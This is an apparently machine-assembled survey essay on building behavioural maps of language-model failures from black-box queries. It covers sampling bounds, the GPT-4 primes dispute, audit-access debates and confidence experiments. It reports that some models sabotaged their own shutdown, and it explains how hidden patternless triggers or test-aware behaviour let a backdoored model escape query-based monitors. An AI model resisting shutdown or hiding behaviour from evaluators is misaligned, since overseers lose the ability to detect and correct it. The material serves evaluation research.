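# Learning a language model's failure patterns from its answers alone

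## What a monitor can observe, and what a behavioural map contains

A large language model is a program that takes a text prompt and produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that shape every reply. While running, it also computes activations, intermediate numbers that users never see. White-box access means being able to read or change weights or activations, while black-box access is limited to sending prompts and reading the replies. Outside auditors usually want more than black-box access, but developers resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe this dispute as unresolved.

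Black-box access is enough to learn a good deal about how a model tends to go wrong. The monitor, which can be a person, a script or a second language model, queries the target model. It then produces a behavioural map, which records the errors that recur, the conditions under which they recur, how often they do, and how uncertain that frequency is.

### Three families of error

Suppose a user preparing a talk asks a model why Marie Curie turned down her second Nobel Prize, and wants a source for the slide. The model replies that Curie declined the 1911 prize in protest at newspaper attacks on her. It cites an article in a journal of the history of chemistry, with author, year and page numbers, and ends with "I am certain of this." In fact, Curie travelled to Stockholm to accept the prize, and the cited article does not exist.

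The last sentence of the reply may show overconfidence, which means that a model's stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. A single error can't establish this, because even a well-calibrated model that states 99% confidence will be wrong about once in a hundred answers. A monitor has to compare stated confidence with correctness over many answers, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) does for a set of labelled claims.

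The reply also answered without checking whether the question's premise was true. Skipping that check differs from not knowing the truth, and a monitor can try to tell which happened by asking about the premise directly. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and put them to six models. The models failed to back off in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. In many of the failures on the second question, then, the models seem to have been able to check the premise but did not. Asking directly worked far less well on real questions from a Reddit forum. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to false-premise questions, which suggests that it often could not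 tell them apart.

Sycophantic fabrication means inventing a fact, source or proof because the user's message expects one. It is a form of sycophancy, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and accuracy, scrutiny or proper doubt is lost as a result. The Curie reply seems to meet all three conditions. Li and colleagues would class its acceptance of the refusal as "premise endorsement", so the families overlap. But it is hard to show from one transcript that the user's expectation caused the fabrication. The model might have produced the same falsehood for a user who expected nothing, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) treats conformity as potentially dependent on the model's own uncertainty. A monitor therefore needs to compare replies to the same prompt with and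 without the cue. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) put the same questions with and without a wrong belief attached, along the lines of "I think the answer is London", and counted the extra errors.

### Grades of black-box access

A monitor with the least access sees only one text reply to one prompt, like someone reading a screenshot. That reply can show that an error happened.

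Sending the same prompt many times adds a frequency, because replies vary. At each step the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ and draws the next token at random with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting; the lower it is, the more often the top-scoring token wins. The scores themselves also wobble between identical requests, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain, since other users' requests in the same batch and differences in hardware affect the arithmetic. Repetition thus separates a slip that turns up once in fifty draws from an answer the model gives nearly every time. It can even help to sort true from false. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references, three times per prompt, and found that 88.9%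 of the citations that recurred in at least two runs were real.

A monitor that controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can hold those instructions fixed or vary them deliberately. Without that control, it can observe only the combined effect of the model and its instructions. Chauvin and colleagues note that three times in 2025, users of the social network X encountered a version of Grok running on a modified system prompt. A behavioural map built from answers collected on those days would have reflected the prompt as much as the model's weights.

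Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. A monitor that can read this reasoning may find that the model noted the false premise and answered anyway, which the final reply would not show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) considers this access valuable but concedes that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed. OpenAI, which monitors its own agents this way, warns that the method may stop working in future.

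Finally, some interfaces return token probabilities: the logarithms of P(*i*), taken at *T* = 1, for the most likely few tokens at each position. The monitor can then see the model's other likely tokens without having to sample for them. This stretches the term "black-box", because the numbers come from the model's last computation before any text exists, and outsiders have used them to recover internal dimensions of proprietary models. Papers classify this access differently. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) uses the phrase "logprob-enabled black-box interface", while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts token probabilities under "grey-box" and raw reasoning text under "black-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts both under grey-box, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts access to the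 system prompt and usage logs as enough for that label. Readers of a "black-box" result should therefore check which of these the monitor had. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, return token probabilities on request.

How much a monitor loses by seeing only a model's outputs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the information they received. For estimating the gap between a classifier's average outputs for two groups of people, more queries helped a good deal, but access to the internals hardly helped, as expected for a quantity defined on outputs. Access to internals helped more in deciding whether a language model's reply was a lie, meaning a false answer from a model that otherwise answers correctly. They scored this by AUROC, a measure of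 how well a score separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a single layer of activations. This advantage was partly limited to the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds, even auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

### From failure case to map entry

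In *PROBELLM*, a program that automatically searches for a model's errors, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish failure cases from failure modes. A behavioural map depends on this distinction. Let *f*(*x*) be the target model's reply to prompt *x*, *y*\*(*x*) a reference answer, and *V* a verifier that returns 1 if the reply is correct and 0 if not. A failure case is a single prompt *x* for which *V*(*f*(*x*), *y*\*(*x*)) = 0. Huang et al. define a failure mode as a set of failure cases that "share a common error mechanism or underlying cause".

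The procedure cannot establish everything the second definition requires. ProbeLLM has a language model describe how each wrong reply differs from the reference answer, then clusters similar descriptions, but errors with similar descriptions can have different causes. It is safer to speak of a failure pattern, a kind of error that recurs under conditions one can describe, and to leave the cause open. The monitor must also keep the successes, because failures alone don't show how often a pattern occurs.

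Naser's audit supplies what an entry needs. This one concerns haiku-4.5, a small model from Anthropic:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Prompt asks for scholarly references on a topic in one of four academic fields |
| Failure | Cited work has no confirmed match in three bibliographic databases |
| Rate | 56.8% |
| Trials | 6,834 citations |
| 95% interval | 55.6% to 58.0% |
| Date | March 2026 (publication) |

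When prompts on the same topics did not ask for references, the ten models gave no citations in 3,030 replies. Naser concludes that the prompt induces the fabrication. This is correct but limited, since a model that cites nothing cannot invent a citation.

The interval is probably too narrow. Its width matches the textbook formula for 6,834 independent trials, but citations come in lists, and the prompts repeated one another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 linked responses can carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones. The date also matters because the model behind a name can change. At six providers they monitored, Chauvin and colleagues detected between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year.

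### A standard of correctness and a population of inputs

Zhao's account of software reliability shows why a rate means nothing without two further choices. In a form that allows for varying replies,

failure rate = Σₓ P(*x*) · *q*(*x*),

where P(*x*) is how often input *x* occurs in the population of interest and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the reply to it fails. Someone has to decide what counts as failing, and someone has to decide which inputs to draw.

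The standard may be a reference answer, as in ProbeLLM, or a check by a program, a human or an LLM judge (a language model that grades replies). All of these are sometimes wrong. In Naser's audit, a program scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how well it matched database records and confirmed only those scoring 80 or above. When a second model with web search rechecked samples, it found that 71 of 75 citations scoring 65 to 79 were real, as were 8 of 75 scoring below 65. The 56.8% figure is therefore probably too high. It also covers only whether citations exist. A real citation can still fail to support the claim it follows, which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats as a separate failure.

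The choice of LLM judge and the way its scores are handled can change a measured rate further. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded one fixed set of replies for misaligned content several times, changing only the judge model and the treatment of borderline scores. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. High agreement with human graders is not enough to show that a rate is reliable. One deception benchmark reported 97.1% agreement, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide the answer.

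The choice of inputs can matter even more. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models answered 5,760 questions about facts that the supplied text never stated, and no model invented a specific answer. This is compatible with the 56.8% for citations because the inputs were different. The share of questions that rest on a false premise also depends on where the questions come from. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13% rested on a false premise, whereas in some benchmarks every question does.

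The share of false-premise questions in a benchmark can change which model has the lower failure rate. For example, a hypothetical model A might mishandle 50% of false-premise questions and 2% of sound ones, while model B mishandles 5% of false-premise questions but wrongly "corrects" 30% of sound ones. If every question has a false premise, B fails a tenth as often as A. If only 13% do, A fails on about 8% of questions and B on about 27%. Wang and colleagues found this reversal in practice. Methods that improved models on false premises made them reject true ones, and plain answering scored best under the 13% weighting.

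For the same reason, a search that hunts for errors can't estimate how often users encounter them. The small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 86% of ProbeLLM's questions incorrectly when the search started from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, but that rate depends on the search as well as the model.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim a monitor can make is that a particular error happened. A transcript and a standard of correctness are enough to support it. The Curie exchange would have provided both if it had been real.

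A rate claim specifies how often the error recurs on a given set of inputs. Gupta and colleagues offer the template "under setting *S* and evaluator *E*, behaviour *B* occurs at rate *p*". Every term has to be filled in, and the claim applies only to the inputs tested.

Prediction covers inputs that nobody has tried yet. If these come from the same population as the tested inputs, the measured failure rate can be applied to them with a margin of error. Zhao gives the example of accepting a customer-support model only if the upper 95% bound on serious failures per billing dispute stays under 2.5%, for stated customers and a stated version. If the new inputs differ in kind, the prediction itself has to be tested. Asking the model to predict its own failures is a poor substitute. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested models' forecasts of their own failure rates under particular conditions,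 such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given school subject when a user pushed back. Even in the most generous version, these forecasts did worse than one made without consulting the model.

The strongest claim identifies a cause inside the model. By varying its prompts, a monitor can show that an external factor, such as a user's stated belief, causes an error, but it cannot observe how the belief does so inside the model. Gupta and colleagues ask for an intervention to support a claim at this level. They cite a case in which researchers removed one direction from the activations of several open models, after which the models stopped refusing harmful requests and their general abilities barely changed. Black-box access does not allow such interventions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises the difficulty by showing that if a model's behaviour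 depends on signs that it is being tested, two hypotheses about it can fit every exchange observed so far and still predict different behaviour in the rest.

Researchers sometimes infer the cause of a behaviour from how often it occurs. Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown even when instructed to allow it, and took this as evidence about self-preservation. According to Gupta and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and Nanda then traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. The models had sabotaged their shutdown, but explaining why required a different kind of evidence.

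## Theoretical results on what queries can prove

A monitor that has never seen a model fail can still use simple counting to put an upper limit on the model's failure rate. The limit holds for inputs like those the monitor tried. Harder problems arise when users send different inputs, or when rival explanations predict the same replies.

### What a run of correct answers rules out

Suppose a failure occurs with probability *p* on each query, and the monitor draws *n* queries independently from the population of inputs of interest. The probability that all *n* queries miss the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure rate is 1%, 100 queries would all miss it 37% of the time, so 100 correct answers are rather weak evidence that the failure is absent.

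To get a limit, the monitor looks for failure rates that would have made its clean run surprising, where "surprising" conventionally means a probability below 5%. The largest rate that survives this test satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 correct answers the upper limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such runs would contain no failures. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below the limit, which would also depend on prior beliefs about the model.

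The same calculation gives the number of queries needed to keep the risk of missing the failure below a chosen level. Let η be that level. Because 1 − *p* is never more than exp(−*p*), the chance that all *n* queries miss is at most exp(−*pn*), which falls to η once *n* reaches ln(1/η)/*p*. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) writes ε for *p* and works out the case of a one-in-1,000 failure. A 95% chance of seeing the failure takes 2,996 queries, and a 99% chance takes 4,606. The theorem presents these numbers as requirements, though the proof shows only that they suffice. The difference is small, since the exact minimum for 95% is 2,995. The first failure appears after 1,000 queries on average, but a monitor that stops after 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of having seen none.

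The limit depends on how the queries are sampled. Correlated queries provide less evidence than independent ones, and sending one prompt 3,000 times limits the failure rate on that prompt alone. A lenient judge also weakens the result. If an LLM judge recognises only 80% of failures, the failures it can report occur at a rate of 0.8*p*, and the number of queries needed rises from 2,996 to 3,745. Even a low limit can allow a lot of harm. In a service that sends ten million replies a day, a failure rate just under one in 1,000 would produce almost 10,000 failures daily. Estimating or bounding rates too low to sample directly requires further assumptions about how failures are distributed.

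### Two models that differ only on trigger inputs

Srivastava's main theorems deal with a mismatch between testing and use. One example is a self-driving car whose test drives included hardly any snow, but whose owner drives where it snows on nearly every trip.

The formal version has two candidate models, one safe and one unsafe. They respond identically to every input except a set of triggers, which switch on the unsafe behaviour. Triggers make up at most a fraction ε of the test inputs and at least a fraction δ of the inputs users send. Each reply has a loss between 0 and 1 that measures its harm, and *L* is the unsafe model's average loss on triggers minus its average loss on other inputs. The monitor has to estimate the average loss on the inputs users send, without being told which model it has and without a sample of those inputs.

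A passive monitor draws *m* inputs at random from the test set and reads the model's replies. The bound on its accuracy follows in four steps.

1. A query can tell the models apart only if it is a trigger, which happens with probability at most ε. All *m* queries therefore miss the triggers with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, and the monitor then sees the same replies from either model.
2. In use, the average losses of the two models differ by at least δ*L*.
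3. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between those two losses is off by at least δ*L*/2.
4. If both models are equally likely, a monitor that has seen no trigger can do no better than toss a coin. It ends up on the wrong side with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives

expected error ≥ (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

However the monitor processes the replies, its expected error is at least this large for one of the two models.

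Suppose one test input in 100,000 is a trigger (ε = 0.00001) and the monitor sends *m* = 10,000 queries. In use, a fifth of all inputs are triggers (δ = 0.2). Every trigger makes the unsafe model do the greatest possible harm, and other inputs cause none (*L* = 1). The monitor sees no trigger with probability 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.905. Its expected error is therefore at least 0.05 × 0.905 ≈ 0.045, when the true loss is either 0 or 0.2. The actual error is somewhat larger than this bound. Even a monitor that knew both candidates and reported 0.1 whenever it saw no trigger would be off by about 0.09 on average. A monitor would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a trigger.

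An adaptive monitor picks each query in the light of earlier replies and can try any input it likes. To defeat it, Srivastava makes the set of triggers patternless. A hash function, which turns each input into a random-looking number between 0 and 1, decides the matter: inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. No reply then carries any hint about where the triggers lie, so every new query hits one with probability ε, however cleverly the monitor chose it. Over *m* queries the chance of a hit is at most *m*ε. If none hits, the monitor is back to tossing a coin, and the same argument gives

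expected error ≥ (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

The bound no longer contains δ because a patternless set makes up, on average, the same share ε of any population of inputs, including the inputs users send. With the numbers above, the bound is about 0.000002, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the passive bound.

In a further theorem, the large gap returns because whoever supplies the inputs when the model is in use has a secret key for producing triggers. Under standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions, a monitor without the key cannot find a trigger in any feasible amount of time.

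### How far these theorems reach

All three results concern worst cases. Srivastava builds models that are as hard to test as possible and says the bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

The adaptive bound is also less alarming than it looks, because a monitor that reported no added risk would underestimate the unsafe model's loss by only ε*L* on average over the possible trigger sets, which is 0.00001 in the example. The theorem does show that no way of choosing queries can raise the chance of finding a patternless trigger above *m*ε. As Srivastava concedes, a trigger can be rare in testing and common in use under these conditions only if someone on the deployment side has privileged information.

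The passive bound allows a large gap without any secret key, but only because the monitor samples blindly from the wrong population. In the snow example, anyone who knows where the manufacturer sells its cars can ask for test drives in snow. The theorem is a better argument for finding out what users will send than against black-box access, since the monitor's error comes from its choice of inputs.

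Ordinary errors are often frequent enough to find with a small number of questions. Jung and Gonen measured a 16.2% failure rate on direct questions about invented terms. At that rate, 17 questions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Errors also tend to cluster by topic or type of prompt, but clustering saves queries only if the monitor has some indication of where to look. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a certain error, and all these errors fall within one of a hundred equally common topics, so that 10% of replies on that topic contain the error. A monitor that tests this topic needs 29 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the error. Testing all hundred topics this way takes 2,900 queries, only slightly fewer than blind sampling.

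A monitor usually has clues about where a model fails. A user's complaint or a similar error in another model may point to the right topic, and after the first failure the monitor can try close variants of the same prompt. Srivastava's construction is designed to remove such clues. The two models agree on everything except triggers, and inputs similar to a trigger are no more likely than others to be triggers. The construction therefore applies more directly to a deliberately planted backdoor, or to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, than to ordinary failures.

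### Different machines with the same answers

A theorem about finite-state machines limits what queries can show about why a model fails. These machines have a finite number of internal states and move between them by fixed rules as inputs arrive. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite set of experiments on it, other machines exist that would have given the same results. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that experiments can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more.

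A sealed box has one button and a light, which has shone green on each of 100 presses. The box may have a single state and always show green, or it may contain a counter that turns the light red on press 101. These two boxes are observationally equivalent so far, meaning that either would have produced the same 100 green lights. One more press would tell them apart, but a green light on that press wouldn't rule out a box that turns red on press 102.

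Prior knowledge can end this regress. If the maker guarantees that the box has at most 100 states, then 100 presses have taken it through every state it will ever reach, and the light will stay green. Moore's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns "a completely unknown machine". Even with such a machine, people can still model the system and design better experiments, as Fields stresses, but they can't assume that the model is complete.

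Testing every possible prompt is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* applies the idea of equivalence to these models. Two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under an evaluation if they assign the same probability to every set of data the evaluation could produce. Those data may be complete transcripts or only a total score. If a monitor keeps only the score, two hypotheses can therefore be equivalent even though the transcripts would have distinguished them.

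Some further experiment could expose any of Moore's alternative machines, but programs can also differ in ways that no query can detect. For example, one program might multiply numbers below 1,000 by looking up a stored table, and another by long multiplication. A monitor that sees only the products can't tell which program it has, whatever numbers it chooses. A monitor with several explanations for an error therefore needs to identify which of them predict different answers on inputs it could still try.

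### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), a paper whose findings were disputed, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI then offered to developers. They asked each version whether numbers such as 17077 were prime, telling it to think step by step and then answer yes or no. In the first release of the paper, accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version. Some news outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

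Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. They then tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always called them prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. They interpreted this to mean that neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime, and that only the default answer had changed.

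Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and happens only once. Fine-tuning, a much cheaper later stage that developers repeat regularly, affects which capabilities appear in response to a given prompt. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of capability. In their view, all the versions tested, including two of the older GPT-3.5, were "equally awful" at recognising primes.

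In October, Chen and colleagues revised their test, keeping 500 primes and adding 500 random composites between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If GPT-4 had switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite", it would have scored 50% both times. So the answers from the March version of GPT-4 must have depended on the number it was given.

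GPT-4 need not have been testing the numbers for divisors, however. A rule that calls a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise, would correctly identify about 67% of the composites in this range. It would therefore score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 did in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had blocked such shortcuts by using only composites with no factor below 30. Comparing results on the two tests separates explanations that a single accuracy figure cannot.

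| Rule or model | Correct on primes | Correct on random composites | Correct on composites with no factor below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Looks at the last digit only | 100% | about 67% | 0% |
| Tries every possible divisor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | almost never |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | almost always |

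The June version's answers fit a fixed answer of "composite". The March version's answers fit the last-digit rule better than they fit either fixed answer or a real test of divisors. That doesn't prove it followed the rule, because other shortcuts would give similar figures. But "equally awful" seems too strong if recognizing easy composites has any value. "Lost the ability to test for primes" also seems wrong, since the March version apparently couldn't test for them either.

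The model's written steps are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues read the March version's steps for eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound, apart from some arithmetic slips. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that for 19997 it listed the primes to divide by, then asserted without showing any division that none of them divided the number. VentureBeat reported Narayanan's complaint that Chen's team had mistaken mimicry for reasoning. For 17077, the steps began with an easy check, whether the number was even, and ended with the same kind of unsupported assertion. Steps like these would produce roughly the same scores as a last-digit rule.

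A third explanation is that the instruction to write out steps stopped working. Chen and colleagues repeated the test without it. In March the instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it made almost no difference (51.0% and 51.1%), and the average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to four, so the model had evidently stopped writing out steps. It might have done as well as the March version if a different prompt had got it to write them.

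One could have tested this by telling the June version to print the remainder for each possible divisor before answering. Narayanan and Kapoor say printed remainders would be clear evidence of reasoning. If accuracy had then risen to 84% or more, this would have shown that the model still had the capability and only its response to the old prompt had changed. If accuracy had stayed at 51%, the question would have remained open, because some other prompt might have worked. In slides from October that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability out.

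In another case from the same paper, an extra check did settle the matter. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty easy programming problems and sent its replies straight to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, so the code couldn't run as sent. With the marks removed, 70% of its answers passed, against 52% for the March version, so the code had improved even though the replies were less useful to anyone whose software expected bare code.

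Neither experiment explains why OpenAI's model changed. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that the new fine-tuning data might have contained fewer primes and more composites. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested that an effort to make the model safer might also have made it terser. Either change could have produced the June replies, and deciding between them would require OpenAI's training records.

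### The argument over access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors should get more than query access. At the time, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on queries, as far as the public knew. They argued that there are so many possible inputs that a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter, and any bias in those guesses carries over to the results. The test made up entirely of primes is an example. Such an auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately, for instance by switching off a content filter to see what the model would have said without it. And a developer who knows the test in advance can correct the model's replies to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

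White-box access lets auditors use gradients, which measure how a small change to an input would change the output, to guide the search for inputs that cause failures. Auditors can also study the activations behind a reply, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not normally display. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

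Access to the model's weights or training data would have helped in the primes case. An auditor with the June version's weights could have fine-tuned it on a few worked examples. If accuracy had returned at once, that would have suggested the model still had the skill, since it was unlikely to have relearned it from so few examples. The training data could have shown whether composites had come to outnumber primes.

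*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines how much access to a model researchers need for different kinds of conclusion. A closed model, which returns only text, is enough for an existence proof, because one example shows that a system can do something or can fail in some way. It can support performance measurements only in principle, because the provider may change or withdraw it. The two versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number study are already gone, so nobody can repeat that half of the experiment. The paper rules out closed models for conclusions about internal mechanisms. Even open weights are enough only sometimes, because a researcher may also need the training data or code.

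Michaelov and colleagues also treat the difficulty of separating a model from its system prompt as part of a wider "credit assignment problem", since filters, web search and other software may shape a chatbot's replies too. For example, a hidden instruction to answer in one word could have shortened GPT-4's replies, as could new weights. They accept that researchers could still evaluate the product as a whole if its version stayed fixed, provided they gave up on explaining its behaviour. Losing that explanation matters less for a behavioural map than for a theory of language models, since users also deal with the whole product.

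Some of the missing information would also matter to a map. Most methods for estimating a model's confidence use the probabilities it assigns to its output. A monitor without access to these can ask the model to state a probability in words, but Michaelov and colleagues warn that the stated probability is not guaranteed to match the assigned one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offers the best reply to the demand for more access. It treats black-box access as the minimum an informative audit requires and examines when anything stronger is necessary. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. They work the same way whatever the system's internal design, are easy to repeat, and carry less risk than handing over the weights. The paper overstates the reliability of the results by describing them as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice,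 since a model may act differently under test and the provider may change it afterwards. But because a failure rate is defined on outputs, an auditor who predicts one from activations still has to check the prediction against the model's outputs.

Srivastava's work might seem to answer this, because it includes a theorem in which white-box access escapes the limits on queries. The auditor has a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and flags likely triggers. Enough samples to estimate the loss in use within a tolerance *t*, with a risk of failure η, are

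*m* = (18/(γ²*t*²)) ln(12/η),

where γ is the quality of the probe and equals 1 if it never errs. For a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% risk, a perfect probe needs about 39,500 inputs from testing and as many from actual use.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the white-box auditor receives samples of what users send and the passive monitor does not. A black-box monitor with those samples could skip the probe, score the replies and average the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava's proof also uses, 738 samples would be enough. The white-box result therefore does not show that looking inside the model made the estimate possible. Both figures are sufficient numbers rather than minimums, so their ratio means little.

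The theorem also assumes that a working probe exists. In Srivastava's comparison with practical defences against backdoors, the patternless trigger defeats both methods that look for clusters in the activations and those that look for telltale changes in the weights. The hardest case for queries is therefore also hard for these white-box tools. To study whether a model's internals offer usable clues in less extreme cases, researchers have planted faults in models and given auditors different levels of access.

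## Experiments that measure overconfidence

To measure overconfidence, a monitor needs to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. It can check correctness with a reference answer or a judge, as it would for any other error. Confidence is harder to get from text alone. The monitor can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or repeat the question and see how often the answers agree. It can also tell the model that mistakes will be penalized and let it decline to answer.

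### Percentages and repeated answers

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes a single query. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen commercial models four-option questions and asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 meant certainty and 25 a random guess. The model generates this number as text, so it may depend on the wording of the request as much as on the model's chance of being right. Fifty of the 200 questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these, the better models tended to state 25%, the figure the prompt gave for a random guess, even though they picked the right option far more often than that.

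Asking a model the same question several times can expose a guess, even if the model doesn't state its confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A monitor comparing the replies would have detected the guessing without knowing the right date. But a model can also repeat a mistake. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3. At least five of the answers must have been the same, so a confidence score based on agreement would have given a wrong answer 50% or more.

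A model often gives the same wrong answer twice. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model replied to every question twice, and its answer was discarded if it judged the two replies inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. About three-quarters of its remaining answers were right. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell only from 30% to 20%, and about 63% of the remaining answers were right. Claude had already declined a third of the questions, perhaps the ones on which its guesses would have varied most.

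Agreement also depends on temperature. At temperatures near zero, the model repeats nearly every answer, so agreement is high whether or not the model is right.

### Declining under a penalty

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, answering scores

*c* − (1 − *c*)λ

on average, which beats abstaining when *c* is above λ/(1 + λ). The break-even point is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. By raising the penalty until the model declines, a monitor could in principle bracket its confidence without asking for a number.

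This works only if the model weighs the penalty against its own chance of error. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. The researchers then used the break-even rule and the stated percentages, instead of the models' own decisions, to determine which questions to answer. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score, in GPT-5-nano's case from −0.688 to −0.004. But the percentages were so inflated that every model still scored below the 0 it would have earned by declining every question.

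A high abstention rate can be just as misleading. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models with a prompt that told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. On average they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the rate to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that declines a question at a low threshold should also decline it at a higher one, but one version showed this kind of inconsistency on 40% of the questions.

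The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero on SimpleQA at penalties of 3 and 9. Larger models may therefore respond to the stakes more than Moon's small models do, but not enough for a monitor to infer their confidence from their decisions.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

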